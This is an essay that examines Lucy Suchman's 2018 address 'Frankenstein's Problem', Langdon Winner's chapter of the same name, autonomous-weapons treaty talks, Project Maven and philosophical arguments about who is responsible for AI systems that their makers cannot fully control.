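# Lucy Suchman's "Frankenstein's Problem" (2018) and the responsibility of those who make algorithmic systems

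## The 2018 address and the book chapter it is named after

*Frankenstein's Problem*, by Lucy Suchman (2018), is a six-page paper about what people owe to the technologies they make once those technologies are beyond their control. Suchman is an American anthropologist and professor emerita at Lancaster University in England. She works in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology. She spent 22 years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where she became known for a video study of office workers and scientists struggling with a photocopier. The paper grew out of an invited address she gave in San Francisco on 11 December 2018, two hundred years after Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein*. It shares its title with the last chapter of a 1977 book by the political theorist Langdon Winner.

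Suchman spoke to information-systems researchers at a two-day conference at San Francisco State University, held by Working Group 8.2 of the International Federation for Information Processing, which studies information systems in organisations. In the call for papers for IFIP 8.2's *Living with Monsters*, the organisers took stock market crashes set off by trading algorithms as a sign that people's control over any one technology was shrinking, and asked whether the things people had made were now juggernauts. They wrote that most people help to make the monster, for instance by using social media while criticising the intrusions on their privacy, and asked, "What does it mean to take care of the monsters in our midst?" The organisers had therefore already raised the subject of care before Suchman spoke, and had also cited Winner. Schultze, Aanestad and colleagues placed her text on pages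 13 to 18 of the proceedings, *Living with Monsters*, between their own introduction and the other keynote address, by Paul Edwards.

Suchman argues that nobody controls the life of a technology, but that people are still implicated in what becomes of things they cannot control. Those who take part in science and technology therefore have to stay in relation with what they have helped to make, whether with affection or by opposing it. But a relation is not enough, since a master also has one to a slave. Her cases are a humanoid show robot, autonomous weapons and a military project to analyse drone footage. She uses them to ask whom people mark as not belonging with "us" when they build such machines and tell stories about them. She calls this the politics of alterity, or otherness.

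### The plot of the novel

Victor Frankenstein, a young man from Geneva studying at the University of Ingolstadt, discovers how to give life to dead matter. He works for nearly two years and builds a man about eight feet tall. When the creature opens his eyes, Victor is disgusted and runs from the room. The creature finds him in bed, lifts the curtain, grins, makes some sounds and stretches out a hand. Victor runs again and spends the night in the courtyard. The next day he finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy.

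They meet again about two years later, on a glacier facing Mont Blanc. Victor's small brother William is dead by then, and Victor suspects the creature of killing him. "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine towards you," the creature tells him. He says he learned to make sense of the world alone and to speak by listening to a family through a cottage wall, and that people drove him off wherever he showed himself. Victor admits to feeling for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were". The creature asks for a companion like himself and promises that they will leave human society for good, and Victor agrees.

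Victor starts making the female on a remote island in Orkney. He then begins to fear that she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation", and that the pair might have children and endanger the human species. He tears the unfinished body to pieces while the creature watches at the window. In revenge, the creature strangles Victor's friend Henry Clerval and later kills Victor's bride, Elizabeth, on their wedding night. Victor chases him into the Arctic and dies aboard an explorer's ship.

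In his last speech, Victor grants that he was bound to secure his creature's "happiness and well-being" as far as he could, but says that his duties to his fellow humans came first and that he "did right in refusing" to make him a companion. He recognises a duty to the being he made and a duty to everyone whom that being, or others like him, might harm, and he thinks the two conflict. After Victor dies, the creature mourns over his body, says that he will burn himself on a pyre, and drifts away on an ice raft.

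### Winner's chapter

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) examined an idea he found repeatedly in modern political thought, that technology has escaped human direction and follows its own course. The chapter "Frankenstein's Problem" directly follows one on how large technical systems dissolve responsibility. It opens with the objection that the whole book is only the old Frankenstein myth. Winner replies by asking whether the objector means the novel or the film.

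The film and the novel differ over where the fault lies. In the film plot that Winner sketches, the fault is a defective part. An assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake, the brain makes the monster violent, and the townspeople put things right by killing him. Shelley's novel has no assistant or criminal brain, and her creature works and is gentle at first. The trouble starts with what Victor does next, which Winner calls "a flight from responsibility". Winner also values the novel because the creature can argue his own case, and estimates that the creature speaks or writes a third of the text.

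Winner finds the heart of the story on the title page, where Shelley printed three lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which Adam asks God whether he had ever requested to be made. Winner thinks those lines and the novel are about what happens to created things whose makers fail to provide "a context of sufficient care". He means care in a fairly practical sense. Victor sends a powerful new thing into the world with no plan for its place among people, and the creature comes back to demand one.

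Winner's retelling departs from the novel in places. He has Victor go to a nearby town and confide in an old friend, whereas in the novel Victor stays in Ingolstadt, meets Clerval there by chance and hides the matter from him. This error doesn't weaken Winner's argument, since the real scene reflects worse on Victor. More seriously, Winner writes that the creature "unintentionally" caused a young boy's death. In the novel, the creature learns the surname of the boy, William, declares him his first victim and seizes him by the throat. Winner also omits Clerval's murder and the death of Justine, the servant executed for William's murder. The argument about a maker's duty still holds, because Victor deserts the creature before it has hurt anyone, but Winner's changes make the creature's claim on Victor more sympathetic than in Shelley's novel and Victor's final dilemma look easier than it is.

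Winner then writes that, if his earlier chapters have any validity, Victor's problems have probably become those of "a whole culture". He argues that people put intelligence and concern into a technology while developing it. Once it plainly works, those qualities have less and less influence on what it does to the world, and people begin to "use" it without noticing how it rearranges their lives.

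The analogy is strained here, because Victor is a single maker who knows what he has made, while most people in the culture Winner describes have made nothing of the kind. But both cases involve forgetting. Victor puts his energy into trying to forget, and Winner thinks that all technical activity tends the same way, because people invent things in order to have them and be done with them. They want electricity without having to think about the grid. Winner calls technology "license to forget". He does not conclude that it is evil, and he acknowledges that it has on the whole served people well, but he describes it as "an unfinished creation, largely forgotten and uncared for".

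Winner then names two opposed beliefs that blinded Victor. Victor was at first sure that he would produce something perfect, and later sure that he had produced a disaster that nobody could do anything about. Winner offers the rest of the chapter to readers willing to give up both beliefs.

Winner first separates two views of technology and politics. In the first, which he calls utilitarian-pluralist, technology *requires* legislation. Experts predict side effects and price them, interest groups bargain over who bears the costs, and governments write rules. He says nearly all the influential work of the 1970s was of this kind, including environmental regulation, consumer protection and technology assessment. In the second, technology *is* legislation. A transport network or a factory system already determines how people live and who depends on whom, much as a constitution does, but hardly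 anyone debates it. Winner compares the public to founding fathers who slept through the Philadelphia convention of 1787. He thinks people sleepwalked into these arrangements and could choose others: "Different ideas of social and political life entail different technologies for their realization."

Winner sides with the second view and sharply criticizes the first. He claims that the fact that people use a technology at all matters far more than how they use it, and that regulation may only make old practices look better. This is probably the most contestable step in the chapter, because he concedes that the first approach had already shaped major environmental and consumer laws and gives no reason here to think that those laws changed nothing important.

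### Epistemological Luddism

Winner admits he has no programme ready. He lists what a reader would expect him to recommend: new kinds of technology, a share in the design for the people who will live with the results, systems that non-experts can understand and later alter, less dependence, and a better sense of which means are appropriate. He then partly withdraws the list as utopian, because existing technologies are already in place and nobody has a body of knowledge about how to build differently. In his view, the counterculture of the late 1960s never faced either fact and left the technological structures of ordinary life unchanged.

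Winner proposes getting the missing knowledge through what he calls epistemological Luddism, epistemology being the theory of knowledge. This means dismantling or unplugging a technological system, at least temporarily, to learn what it does for people and to them. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. On Winner's account, they judged a new machine by whether it improved the product and whether it improved the work. He admires these tests but rejects the smashing. He is also less interested in the technical apparatus than in the habits, dependencies and routines that grow up around it.

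He describes three forms that this might take:

- A group agrees to do without the car, the television or the telephone for a while. Its members observe their own withdrawal symptoms, treat them as data, and then decide whether to take the device back and on what terms.
- People who want to reform a factory, school or public agency disconnect some crucial link in it and study the confusion that follows, asking what the institution was for in the first place.
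- When a system breaks down, its owners decline to repair it and look for a different way to live.

Winner considers the last of these the most significant, and it is the hardest to accept. He says he advocates nothing that would endanger anyone's life or safety, yet the systems he thinks society is wastefully propping up include water supply, power and sewers. The recommendation also seems inconsistent with the rest of the chapter, because Winner condemns Victor for walking away from his creation and then recommends that people walk away from some of theirs. He could answer that the Luddite, unlike Victor, keeps watching and means to learn. That answer works well for a month without television, but it is weaker for a city whose sewers have failed, because most of the people affected never agreed to the experiment.

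Winner admits that many readers will find this impractical, and he presents it less as a call to action than as a reply to logical problems his inquiry had raised. The idea has nevertheless lasted. In 2020 the Society for Social Studies of Science awarded its Bernal Prize jointly to Winner and Sharon Traweek. Alfred Nordmann, of the Technical University Darmstadt, responded to Winner's prize lecture by tracing epistemological Luddism to twentieth-century political and artistic modernism.

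### What Suchman takes, and her own reading of the novel

Suchman adopts Winner's diagnosis. She credits him with reading the novel as expressing a deeply ambivalent relationship to technological power, and she organises her own paper around ambivalence. Her list of Shelley's themes (creation, neglect and their consequences) closely follows his. Near the end she quotes his line about sufficient care and calls it the essence of the problem, but she immediately adds that care is ambivalent too, a point Winner does not consider.

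Suchman leaves out nearly everything Winner does with the diagnosis: the two opposed errors, the contrast between technology that needs laws and technology that acts as law, and the unplugging. A short address has little room for these, and she offers her own proposal, continued engagement, instead. Still, a reader who knew Winner only from her paper could think he was merely moralizing about neglect. He thought conscience would achieve little unless the systems people work in changed, and the half of the chapter she omits is his shaky attempt to find out how anyone might change them.

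Suchman's own observation about the novel owes little to Winner. She wants to demystify artificial beings by seeing how people put them together, and Victor's story is nearly useless for that purpose. He mentions "vaults and charnel houses", months of collecting materials, and a large frame, chosen because small parts were difficult to work with. Once he begins, he describes his own exhaustion and excitement. Suchman writes that Shelley is interested overwhelmingly in feelings and relations: passion and labour, family and friendship, guilt and comfort. Even when the creature comes to life, Shelley cares less about how it happens than about how Victor responds. On Suchman's reading, Shelley also isn't much concerned with what made the creature capable of language, reflection or rage.

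Shelley does give whole chapters to the creature's learning. He first has to tell light from sound and hunger from cold. He burns his hand in a fire and works out that wet wood will burn once it has dried. He learns words by matching the cottagers' sounds to things, and later he reads Milton and Plutarch. But the novel doesn't explain how Victor built a being who could learn in this way. Suchman regards such questions as crucial for judging the claims and promises people now make about humanoid robots.

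## The paper's cases: the robot Sophia, autonomous weapons and Project Maven

### Sophia at the United Nations

On 11 October 2017 a humanoid robot named Sophia appeared at a United Nations meeting in New York on technology and sustainable development. The Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics made the robot, and the company's founder, David Hanson, says he modelled its looks on the actress Audrey Hepburn. "I am here to help humanity create the future," it said to the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina J. Mohammed, while slowly raising one arm until its hand was too close to her face. Mohammed grimaced, perhaps only partly as a joke, and the delegates laughed.

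Suchman describes Sophia as "effectively an animatronic manikin" and its conversation with a senior diplomat as closely scripted. People had therefore decided in advance what the robot would say, but the exchange made it seem autonomous. Suchman remarks that the robot's raised hand could be taken for a threat. If she is right about the machine, there was no intention behind the gesture, and viewers read the threat into it.

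Suchman gives almost no technical detail about Sophia. She names SingularityNET as the source of the software but doesn't say what the software did that day. This is a little awkward, because she criticizes Victor for saying so little about how he built his creature. Her point still holds, because a scripted exchange doesn't show what a machine can do without a script. But the example has dated, since ordinary chatbots now hold unscripted conversations and a company could show off a talking machine without writing its lines.

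### The Geneva weapons talks and Suchman's testimony

Suchman says campaigners against autonomous weapons are less worried about Terminator-style humanoids than about the gradual automation of ordinary military systems. She belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, part of a coalition led by Human Rights Watch that wants a ban. The coalition took its case to Geneva, which she finds fitting for a story about Frankenstein. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons there after a UN investigator, Christof Heyns, reported on them in 2013.

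In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) told the delegates on 12 April 2016 that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of war. She used Heyns's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. She confined the argument to human targets, including buildings and vehicles with people in them, and excluded defensive systems that react to an unmistakable signal from an unmanned device. In her account, a system can be more or less automated, but it is either autonomous or not, and it becomes autonomous when its design no longer requires a person to control the choice of target.

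The argument begins with the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must tell combatants from civilians and recognise combatants who are wounded or surrendering. Applying the rule takes what soldiers call situational awareness, an understanding of the political, cultural and other circumstances in which they are acting. Soldiers can't get this understanding from their orders, because nobody who writes an order knows exactly what the people carrying it out will meet. Soldiers ordered to spare civilians therefore still have to decide whether a particular person is a civilian.

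The law doesn't settle this either. On Suchman's reading, the 1949 Geneva Convention calls for common sense, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who isn't a combatant. This vagueness is useful to trained people because it lets them apply a general rule to cases its drafters never imagined. Suchman made the same argument about plans of every kind in her 1987 book, *Plans and Situated Actions*.

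In Suchman's account, a machine's designers have to specify unambiguously the conditions under which it will act, and nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. Cameras and heat sensors may establish that something is a human being. Uniforms would help, but most fighters in current wars don't wear them. Face and gait recognition need either a database of known people or a profile of suspicious ones, and profiles produce false positives. She concluded that lethal autonomous weapon systems violate the law of war and that states should prohibit them.

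In her testimony, Suchman says she argues from empirical evidence and not from principle, and that nobody had shown any progress in giving machines this kind of awareness. That supports calling the problem unsolved, but she holds that it is unsolvable, which no survey of existing machines could establish. Her position depends on her theory of rules, which is a philosophical claim, however much fieldwork it draws on.

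### Machines compared with soldiers

Defenders of the weapons can accept much of this and still object that soldiers also misjudge who is a civilian, and do so while frightened, exhausted or angry. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who contributed to an expert meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has long argued that a robot could use force with more restraint because it does not need to protect itself and can hold its fire until the target is clearly identified. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

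The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raised a related point in Geneva the day before Suchman spoke. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), CNAS objected that a ban based on the current state of technology makes little sense when the technology may improve, and mentioned the sensors that let self-driving cars avoid pedestrians. US delegates went further, claiming that teams of people and machines had already improved discrimination between targets, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 3 No 5*.

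Suchman answered mainly by putting the burden of proof on the proponents and asking them for more than general assertions of progress. The report of the previous year's meeting contained statements that technology "may evolve" and that it "could lead to more discriminating weapons systems", and she observed that neither was an evidence-based statement of fact.

She also doubted that anyone could get the proof. She drew on a distinction the computer scientist David Parnas made in the 1980s, during the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme. Simulated tests can show that software meets its specification. Only repeated trials in realistic conditions, or experience of the system in use, can show that the specification fits the world, and she thought neither was possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. Enemies also work hard to defeat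 any assumption about how they will behave. She replied that teams of people and machines help only while people have time to judge, and that automation keeps shortening that time.

This is a good reason not to take the promised machine on trust, but it doesn't fully answer Arkin, who compares the machine with actual soldiers. Suchman admits that soldiers find distinction increasingly hard. She attributes this partly to irregular warfare and partly to military technology, which gives them more information, some of it noise, and less time. But she doesn't compare the error rates of soldiers and machines, and a proponent who produced a sound comparison would have met much of her demand.

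Part of the testimony is out of date. Suchman added in a footnote that machine learning changed little, because learning systems still depended on data in specified formats. General-purpose models now take in ordinary language, photographs and video, and nobody writes a rule for each thing they recognise. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that December that people can read intentions from a tone of voice or a facial expression, and that machines cannot because they depend on advance programming. That version of the argument is more vulnerable to the same objection. Suchman's point about definitions is less affected. Training or testing a system that picks out combatants requires a large set of past cases with the right answers attached, and in irregular wars people may still dispute those answers long afterwards.

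### The talks since 2018

According to Human Rights Watch, by July 2018, five months before Suchman's address, 26 states supported a ban and more than a hundred had called for some kind of legally binding instrument. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that their December 2021 review conference ended without binding controls.

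In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025, 42 states declared the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that more than 70 supported it a year later. The experts finished on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), states had significantly watered down the group's final report.

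The next review conference closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a more detailed account, following the wording through the last night. Løvold isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome.

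According to Løvold, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold and activists in the Associated Press report hold the United States partly responsible for weakening the text. Ten years earlier, Suchman had told a meeting under the same treaty that these weapons break existing law, but its members have now failed to agree even that a future instrument should contain prohibitions.

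### The doubts Suchman set aside

In the 2018 address, Suchman admits that the testimony involved a compromise. To show that autonomous weapons would be illegal by the military's own standards, she had to suspend her doubts about those standards. One doubt was about the word "autonomy". People treat autonomy as the test of a model human being, but see it in machines as a threat to human control.

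The other doubt concerned the legal principle of distinction, which asks soldiers to separate combatants from civilians as though the two groups were simply there to find. Suchman thinks that violence in practice follows categories of "us" and "them" that are gendered, racialised and unstable. On that view, a machine that exactly reproduced soldiers' judgements would also reproduce their prejudices, and it would be objectionable even if it passed every test in the testimony. She doesn't believe that human targeting is basically sound and merely needs protection from machines, though someone who read only the testimony might conclude that she does.

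Suchman touches on these doubts in her footnotes. She cites Christiane Wilke, who observed that the figure of the "unlawful combatant" brought with it the figure of the suspicious civilian. She also cites Susan Schuppli on "signature strikes", attacks on people whose behaviour matched a pattern that data analysis had associated with terrorists.

Suchman connects robots with this kind of killing through Jennifer Rhee's book *The Robotic Imaginary* (2018). Rhee argues that robotics works from a narrow picture of the human, which assumes that one can recognise a human being by knowing what to look for. People who don't fit that picture, or whose conduct an observer can't interpret, then look less than human. Rhee treats dehumanisation as a kind of evil twin of anthropomorphism, because it creates a difference between beings who would otherwise be recognisably alike, whereas anthropomorphism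 finds a likeness between a person and a thing. She proposes understanding the human through what is unfamiliar and unknowable, instead of using recognition as the test.

Rhee's example is the American drone programme. An analyst watching people from the air knows little about their lives and may have a profile of how militants behave. Ordinary behaviour that the analyst doesn't understand can then count as evidence against the person being watched.

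It is less clear whether robotics is to blame for this. Armies dehumanised their enemies long before anyone built a robot, and Winner described a similar failure with instruments that contained no picture of the human. He quotes *The Air War in Indochina*, a report edited by Raphael Littauer and Norman Uphoff, on the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War. A seismic detector could not distinguish a truck full of arms from a school bus, and a urine detector could not distinguish a military shelter from a woodcutter's shack. The operator probably sat in an air-conditioned trailer hundreds of miles away, where the flashing lights no more represented people to him than the tokens in a board game.

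Those detectors failed because they measured vibration and chemistry, so their case is closer to Suchman's 2016 argument than to Rhee's. Rhee's argument is more helpful for cases where the camera shows a person and the viewer still sees a target. Winner's own comment was about responsibility. He thought the architecture of such systems created "vast webs of extenuating circumstances" that gave everyone in them an excuse. He had little evidence that remoteness also changed behaviour. A retired general had noticed in war games that officers with remote weapons were more willing to call for huge amounts of firepower, but Winner acknowledged that he knew of no rigorous studies.

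### Project Maven

By 2018 American drones had produced a vast store of surveillance video. Project Maven was a Defense Department effort to manage this footage by having software pick out objects in it, and Google supplied some of the AI. Maven was not an autonomous weapon by Suchman's 2016 definition, because no weapon in it chose its own target and people still decided what to do about the objects the software marked. Google protested that the software dealt only with classes of objects. Suchman replies that the objects of interest soon turned out to include vehicles, buildings and people on the ground.

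Several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and to promise that the company would never build warfare technology. Some resigned. Suchman, Peter Asaro and Lilly Irani supported them in a *Guardian* article of 16 May 2018, "Google's march to the business of war must be stopped". In the address, Suchman summarises their case that more automation could only worsen a drone programme that was already arguably illegal and immoral. This goes beyond the testimony's objection that machines could not meet a legal standard, because the fault lies in the programme itself and better object recognition would not correct it.

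In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out surveillance that violates international norms and weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, as quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*.

Maven continued without Google. In May 2024 the data-analysis company Palantir won a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five military commands, Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. As well as searching video, Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines intelligence and other data from many sources and speeds up targeting. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other military systems for analysing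 data. In September 2026 Pentagon officials said that the number of users had doubled since January, to more than 100,000, and that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Harper also reported that a March memo directed military leaders to make Maven a formal, permanent programme.

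Suchman later argued, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), that talk of precision conflates whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that person or building was a legitimate target to begin with. Faster analysis and better guidance can make a weapon more likely to hit its designated target without settling whether the target is legitimate.

Suchman returned to situational awareness in *Imaginaries of Omniscience* (2023). She argued that American planners imagine a complete, real-time picture of the battlefield and treat ambiguity on the ground as noise that hides a clear signal. If her 2016 argument is right, much of that ambiguity is part of the situation itself, and more data won't necessarily remove it.

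Winner had found a comparable gap in the bombing of North Vietnam. A 1966 review found that military intelligence was good at tabulating the physical damage but did not address how the damage affected the enemy's ability and will to fight. The bombing had no measurable direct effect on the North's capacity to support the war in the South. Similarly, the figure of 13,000 targets is evidence of speed and scale, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were lawful.

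### Google's return to military work

On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making them, Google removed its vows on weapons and surveillance from its principles, as Fortune (2025) reported. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI development. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. According to a Kyodo report relayed in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), the agreement excludes fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, though the details were not public. If the report is accurate, the agreement would probably still allow systems like Maven, in which software helps find targets and people approve them.

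On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to put their AI on classified networks. One stated purpose, quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), is to "augment warfighter decision-making". DW reported that the AI company Anthropic was not on the list because of a dispute over restrictions on military use.

Employees protested again, but this time they did not stop the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting it from inside Google's AI laboratory, whose head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". For *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Liguori started at DeepMind in 2023, working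 on systems for routing power through the electricity grid. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday.

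## The argument: makers stay responsible for what they cannot control

Suchman begins her 2018 address with a photograph that the White House photographer Pete Souza took on 1 May 2011. It shows President Barack Obama and his national security team in the Situation Room during the raid on Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, watching video from the scene on a screen outside the frame.

Suchman calls the arrangement a highly complex form of remote control and asks what "control" means here. The people in the room look apprehensive, but little in their faces suggests that they feel responsible. She also offers another reading, that their absorption is the one sign that they feel implicated. Either way, they can only watch something they started and no longer control. She calls this a twenty-first-century form of Frankenstein's problem.

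The photograph illustrates well how people can lose control of events and still be responsible for them. But it is an easy case, because the officials wanted the raid and commanded the people carrying it out. Hardly anyone would deny that they were responsible. The argument is harder to defend when a machine does something that nobody ordered or foresaw.

Suchman states the argument in two dense paragraphs at the end of the paper. She doesn't number the steps, but in order they are roughly these:

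1. Nobody controls the life of a technology.
2. Being unable to control something "does not absolve us of being implicated in its futures".
3. Taking part in science and technology obliges people to stay in relation with what comes of it, through affection or through opposition.
4. Care is itself ambivalent, so a relation is necessary but not sufficient.
5. Picturing the machine as a perfect slave or a cooperative partner keeps domination, or at best mere usefulness, in place, and hides whom people are treating as outsiders.
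6. Monsters may turn back on their makers and question the norms that made them monstrous.

The argument shifts halfway from what makers owe to how people picture machines. The two halves seem to be linked because a duty to stay in relation does not specify what kind of relation it should be, and the usual pictures of machines are bad answers to that question. Suchman gives little support for the first half in the address itself, referring instead to an article she had published sixteen years earlier.

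### Located accountability

In *Located accountabilities in technology production*, Suchman (2002) drew on her two decades at Xerox. She called designers' control over technology "illusory" because design continues after a product leaves the company. Customers have to fit it in with their other equipment, adjust, maintain and partly redesign it, and professional designers rarely see this work. Before that, product developers hand the technology to the sales staff, who hand it to resellers and purchasers, and each group treats the others' work as a closed box.

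Suchman described three positions that designers can take. In the first, which she called "design from nowhere", anonymous professionals define other people's problems in a way that makes the professionals indispensable, then deliver a solution to users they also imagine as being nowhere in particular. Nobody can locate responsibility in this process because its participants don't admit to having a position.

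The term "detached intimacy" describes designers who are deeply involved with their profession and employer but cut off from people who might seriously challenge what they do. This description builds on work by Ina Wagner. Such designers surrender responsibility to the employment relationship.

Suchman's alternative, located accountability, comes from the feminist theorist Donna Haraway. Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from a particular, limited viewpoint, and that people are answerable for what they learn to see. Suchman added that they are also answerable "for what we learn how to build". She holds engineers responsible even if they saw only their own part of a project, because a partial view is always somebody's view, and that person has to answer for it.

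This makes people responsible for their own contribution but not for the whole result. Suchman granted that, in a sense, no single person in a large company is responsible for what everyone there produces together, and that people were known to use this as an excuse. She then asked what people in such a company owed to the process of production.

In one of her examples, lawyers at a large firm described the staff who coded documents for a database as doing mindless work that the firm could automate or outsource. Suchman's team watched the staff and found that the coding required interpretation and judgement. The team and the staff's supervisor began designing software that would relieve the tedium and leave the judgement to people. Then the firm's director of technology told the team that senior managers were considering sending the documents to the Philippines, and asked the team not to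 tell the supervisor.

Suchman's team kept the secret, but went over their progress report with the supervisor and used it to show the managers how much skill the coding required. Meanwhile, the staff found ways to cut their own costs, and by the end of the project their place in the firm seemed secure for the moment. Suchman says only that she hopes her team helped.

The example suggests that continued engagement, as she means it, can be quite modest. It also exposes a weakness in located accountability, which requires designers to recognise their own position but doesn't help them decide whom to put first. The researchers answered to both the managers and the supervisor, and where the two conflicted, the supervisor didn't learn the fact that mattered most to her.

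### The responsibility gap

Many philosophers would deny that makers stay responsible for what they can't control, at least if responsibility means blame. People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how Andreas Matthias applied this idea to learning machines in 2004. He argued that culpability requires knowledge, and that because nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, nobody is culpable for what it does. He concluded that society has to give up either such machines or culpability for their actions. Robert Sparrow later made a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

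Winner had already found a similar idea in the work of the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Minsky was answering the argument that computers do only what their programmers tell them to. He pointed out that a programmer may set up an evolving system without understanding its limits, and so may lack full knowledge of the result and "full responsibility and credit" for it. Winner suspected that Minsky was thinking of pleasant surprises, such as a brilliant game of checkers, and asked what would stop an incomprehensible program from developing "a lethal edge".

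Minsky denied only *full* responsibility, so programmers could still be partly responsible. A programmer who releases a system she knows she doesn't understand still understands her decision to release it.

Winner's seventh chapter, on responsibility, suggests distrusting such excuses because large systems supply them to everyone. Adolf Eichmann defended himself in Jerusalem in 1961 by saying he had been a small cog whose job was to keep the trains running. Lieutenant William Calley, on trial for the massacre of civilians at My Lai, said he was a mere cipher in the army, while his superiors said they were too far away to know what was happening. "Both proximity and distance count as excuses," Winner writes, and everyone is safe "except the victims". Some officials arrange in advance not to hear about wrongdoing so that they can later truthfully deny knowing about it.

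If lack of control were enough to excuse people, they could escape responsibility by joining a large enough organisation. But Winner's cases don't refute Matthias. Eichmann and Calley knew what they were doing, and people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant are to blame for doing so. A programmer who took every reasonable precaution and was still surprised has a much better excuse.

Some writers think there is no real problem here. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who argue that bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders have made the risk as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this begs the question, because people broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge but are still arguing about what it means for AI.

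*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) dismisses the gap as a "mirage" on different grounds. It argues that a machine that can't respond to norms can't bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. This doesn't follow, because the machine's incapacity leaves open the possibility that nobody is responsible, as with an earthquake.

A better answer to Matthias separates blame for an outcome from a duty to act now. Three of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify concern what people must answer for after the event. The other concerns "active responsibility", the duty to promote good results and prevent bad ones. Matthias's argument is about culpability, and someone can have a duty to act without being culpable for anything. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) derives such duties from roles. A driver must guard against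 collisions and a surgeon against harming the patient, though neither has complete control.

Suchman's word "implicated" fits this reading well, though she doesn't define it. Goetze (2022) works out a similar idea in more detail in *Mind the Gap*. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner, people expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even if the parents did nothing wrong. They don't expect this of someone at the next table. Goetze calls the parents' position moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins.

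Goetze argues that computing professionals are entangled with their systems in this way because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training is finished. If an autonomous weapon wrongly kills a child, its makers may owe the family an apology or explanation and may have to change the system. Perhaps they should also drop their military contracts and campaign against such weapons, which is close to what Suchman means by engagement through opposition.

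But Goetze makes the strength of the duty depend on how important the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who regards her work as just a job would then seem to owe less than a colleague who loves it. This odd result would reward the kind of detachment that Suchman criticised in 2002.

Replacing blame with duty doesn't remove every gap, either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who is unaware of her duty because she sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their side effects are not her job.

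### How much control, and who has it

Suchman's claim that nobody controls a technology is too strong if she means it literally. At the end of the 2002 article she writes of the "limited power" of any actor to control production and use, which is easier to defend than calling control illusory. A company can switch off software that runs on its own servers, though it can't recall code it has published. A ban on autonomous weapons, which she urged states in Geneva to adopt, is also a form of control.

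Suchman's two views are consistent if she means that nobody can determine everything that will become of a technology, but people can still decide whether to release it and under what rules. She doesn't say this explicitly in the address, and she probably should have, because "we can't control it" is also convenient for makers to say. *No One to Blame* (2026), an analysis of why nobody ends up accountable for AI, includes among its themes the portrayal of AI as inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond meaningful human control.

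Winner illustrates the danger with a story from 1 August 1914, when Kaiser Wilhelm had second thoughts about a two-front war and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because the arrangements had taken a year of intricate labour and nobody could alter them. Winner's source, the historian Barbara Tuchman, points to evidence that the plan could have been stopped. Winner uses the episode as an example of people losing control, but it may equally be an example of Moltke wrongly claiming that they had lost it.

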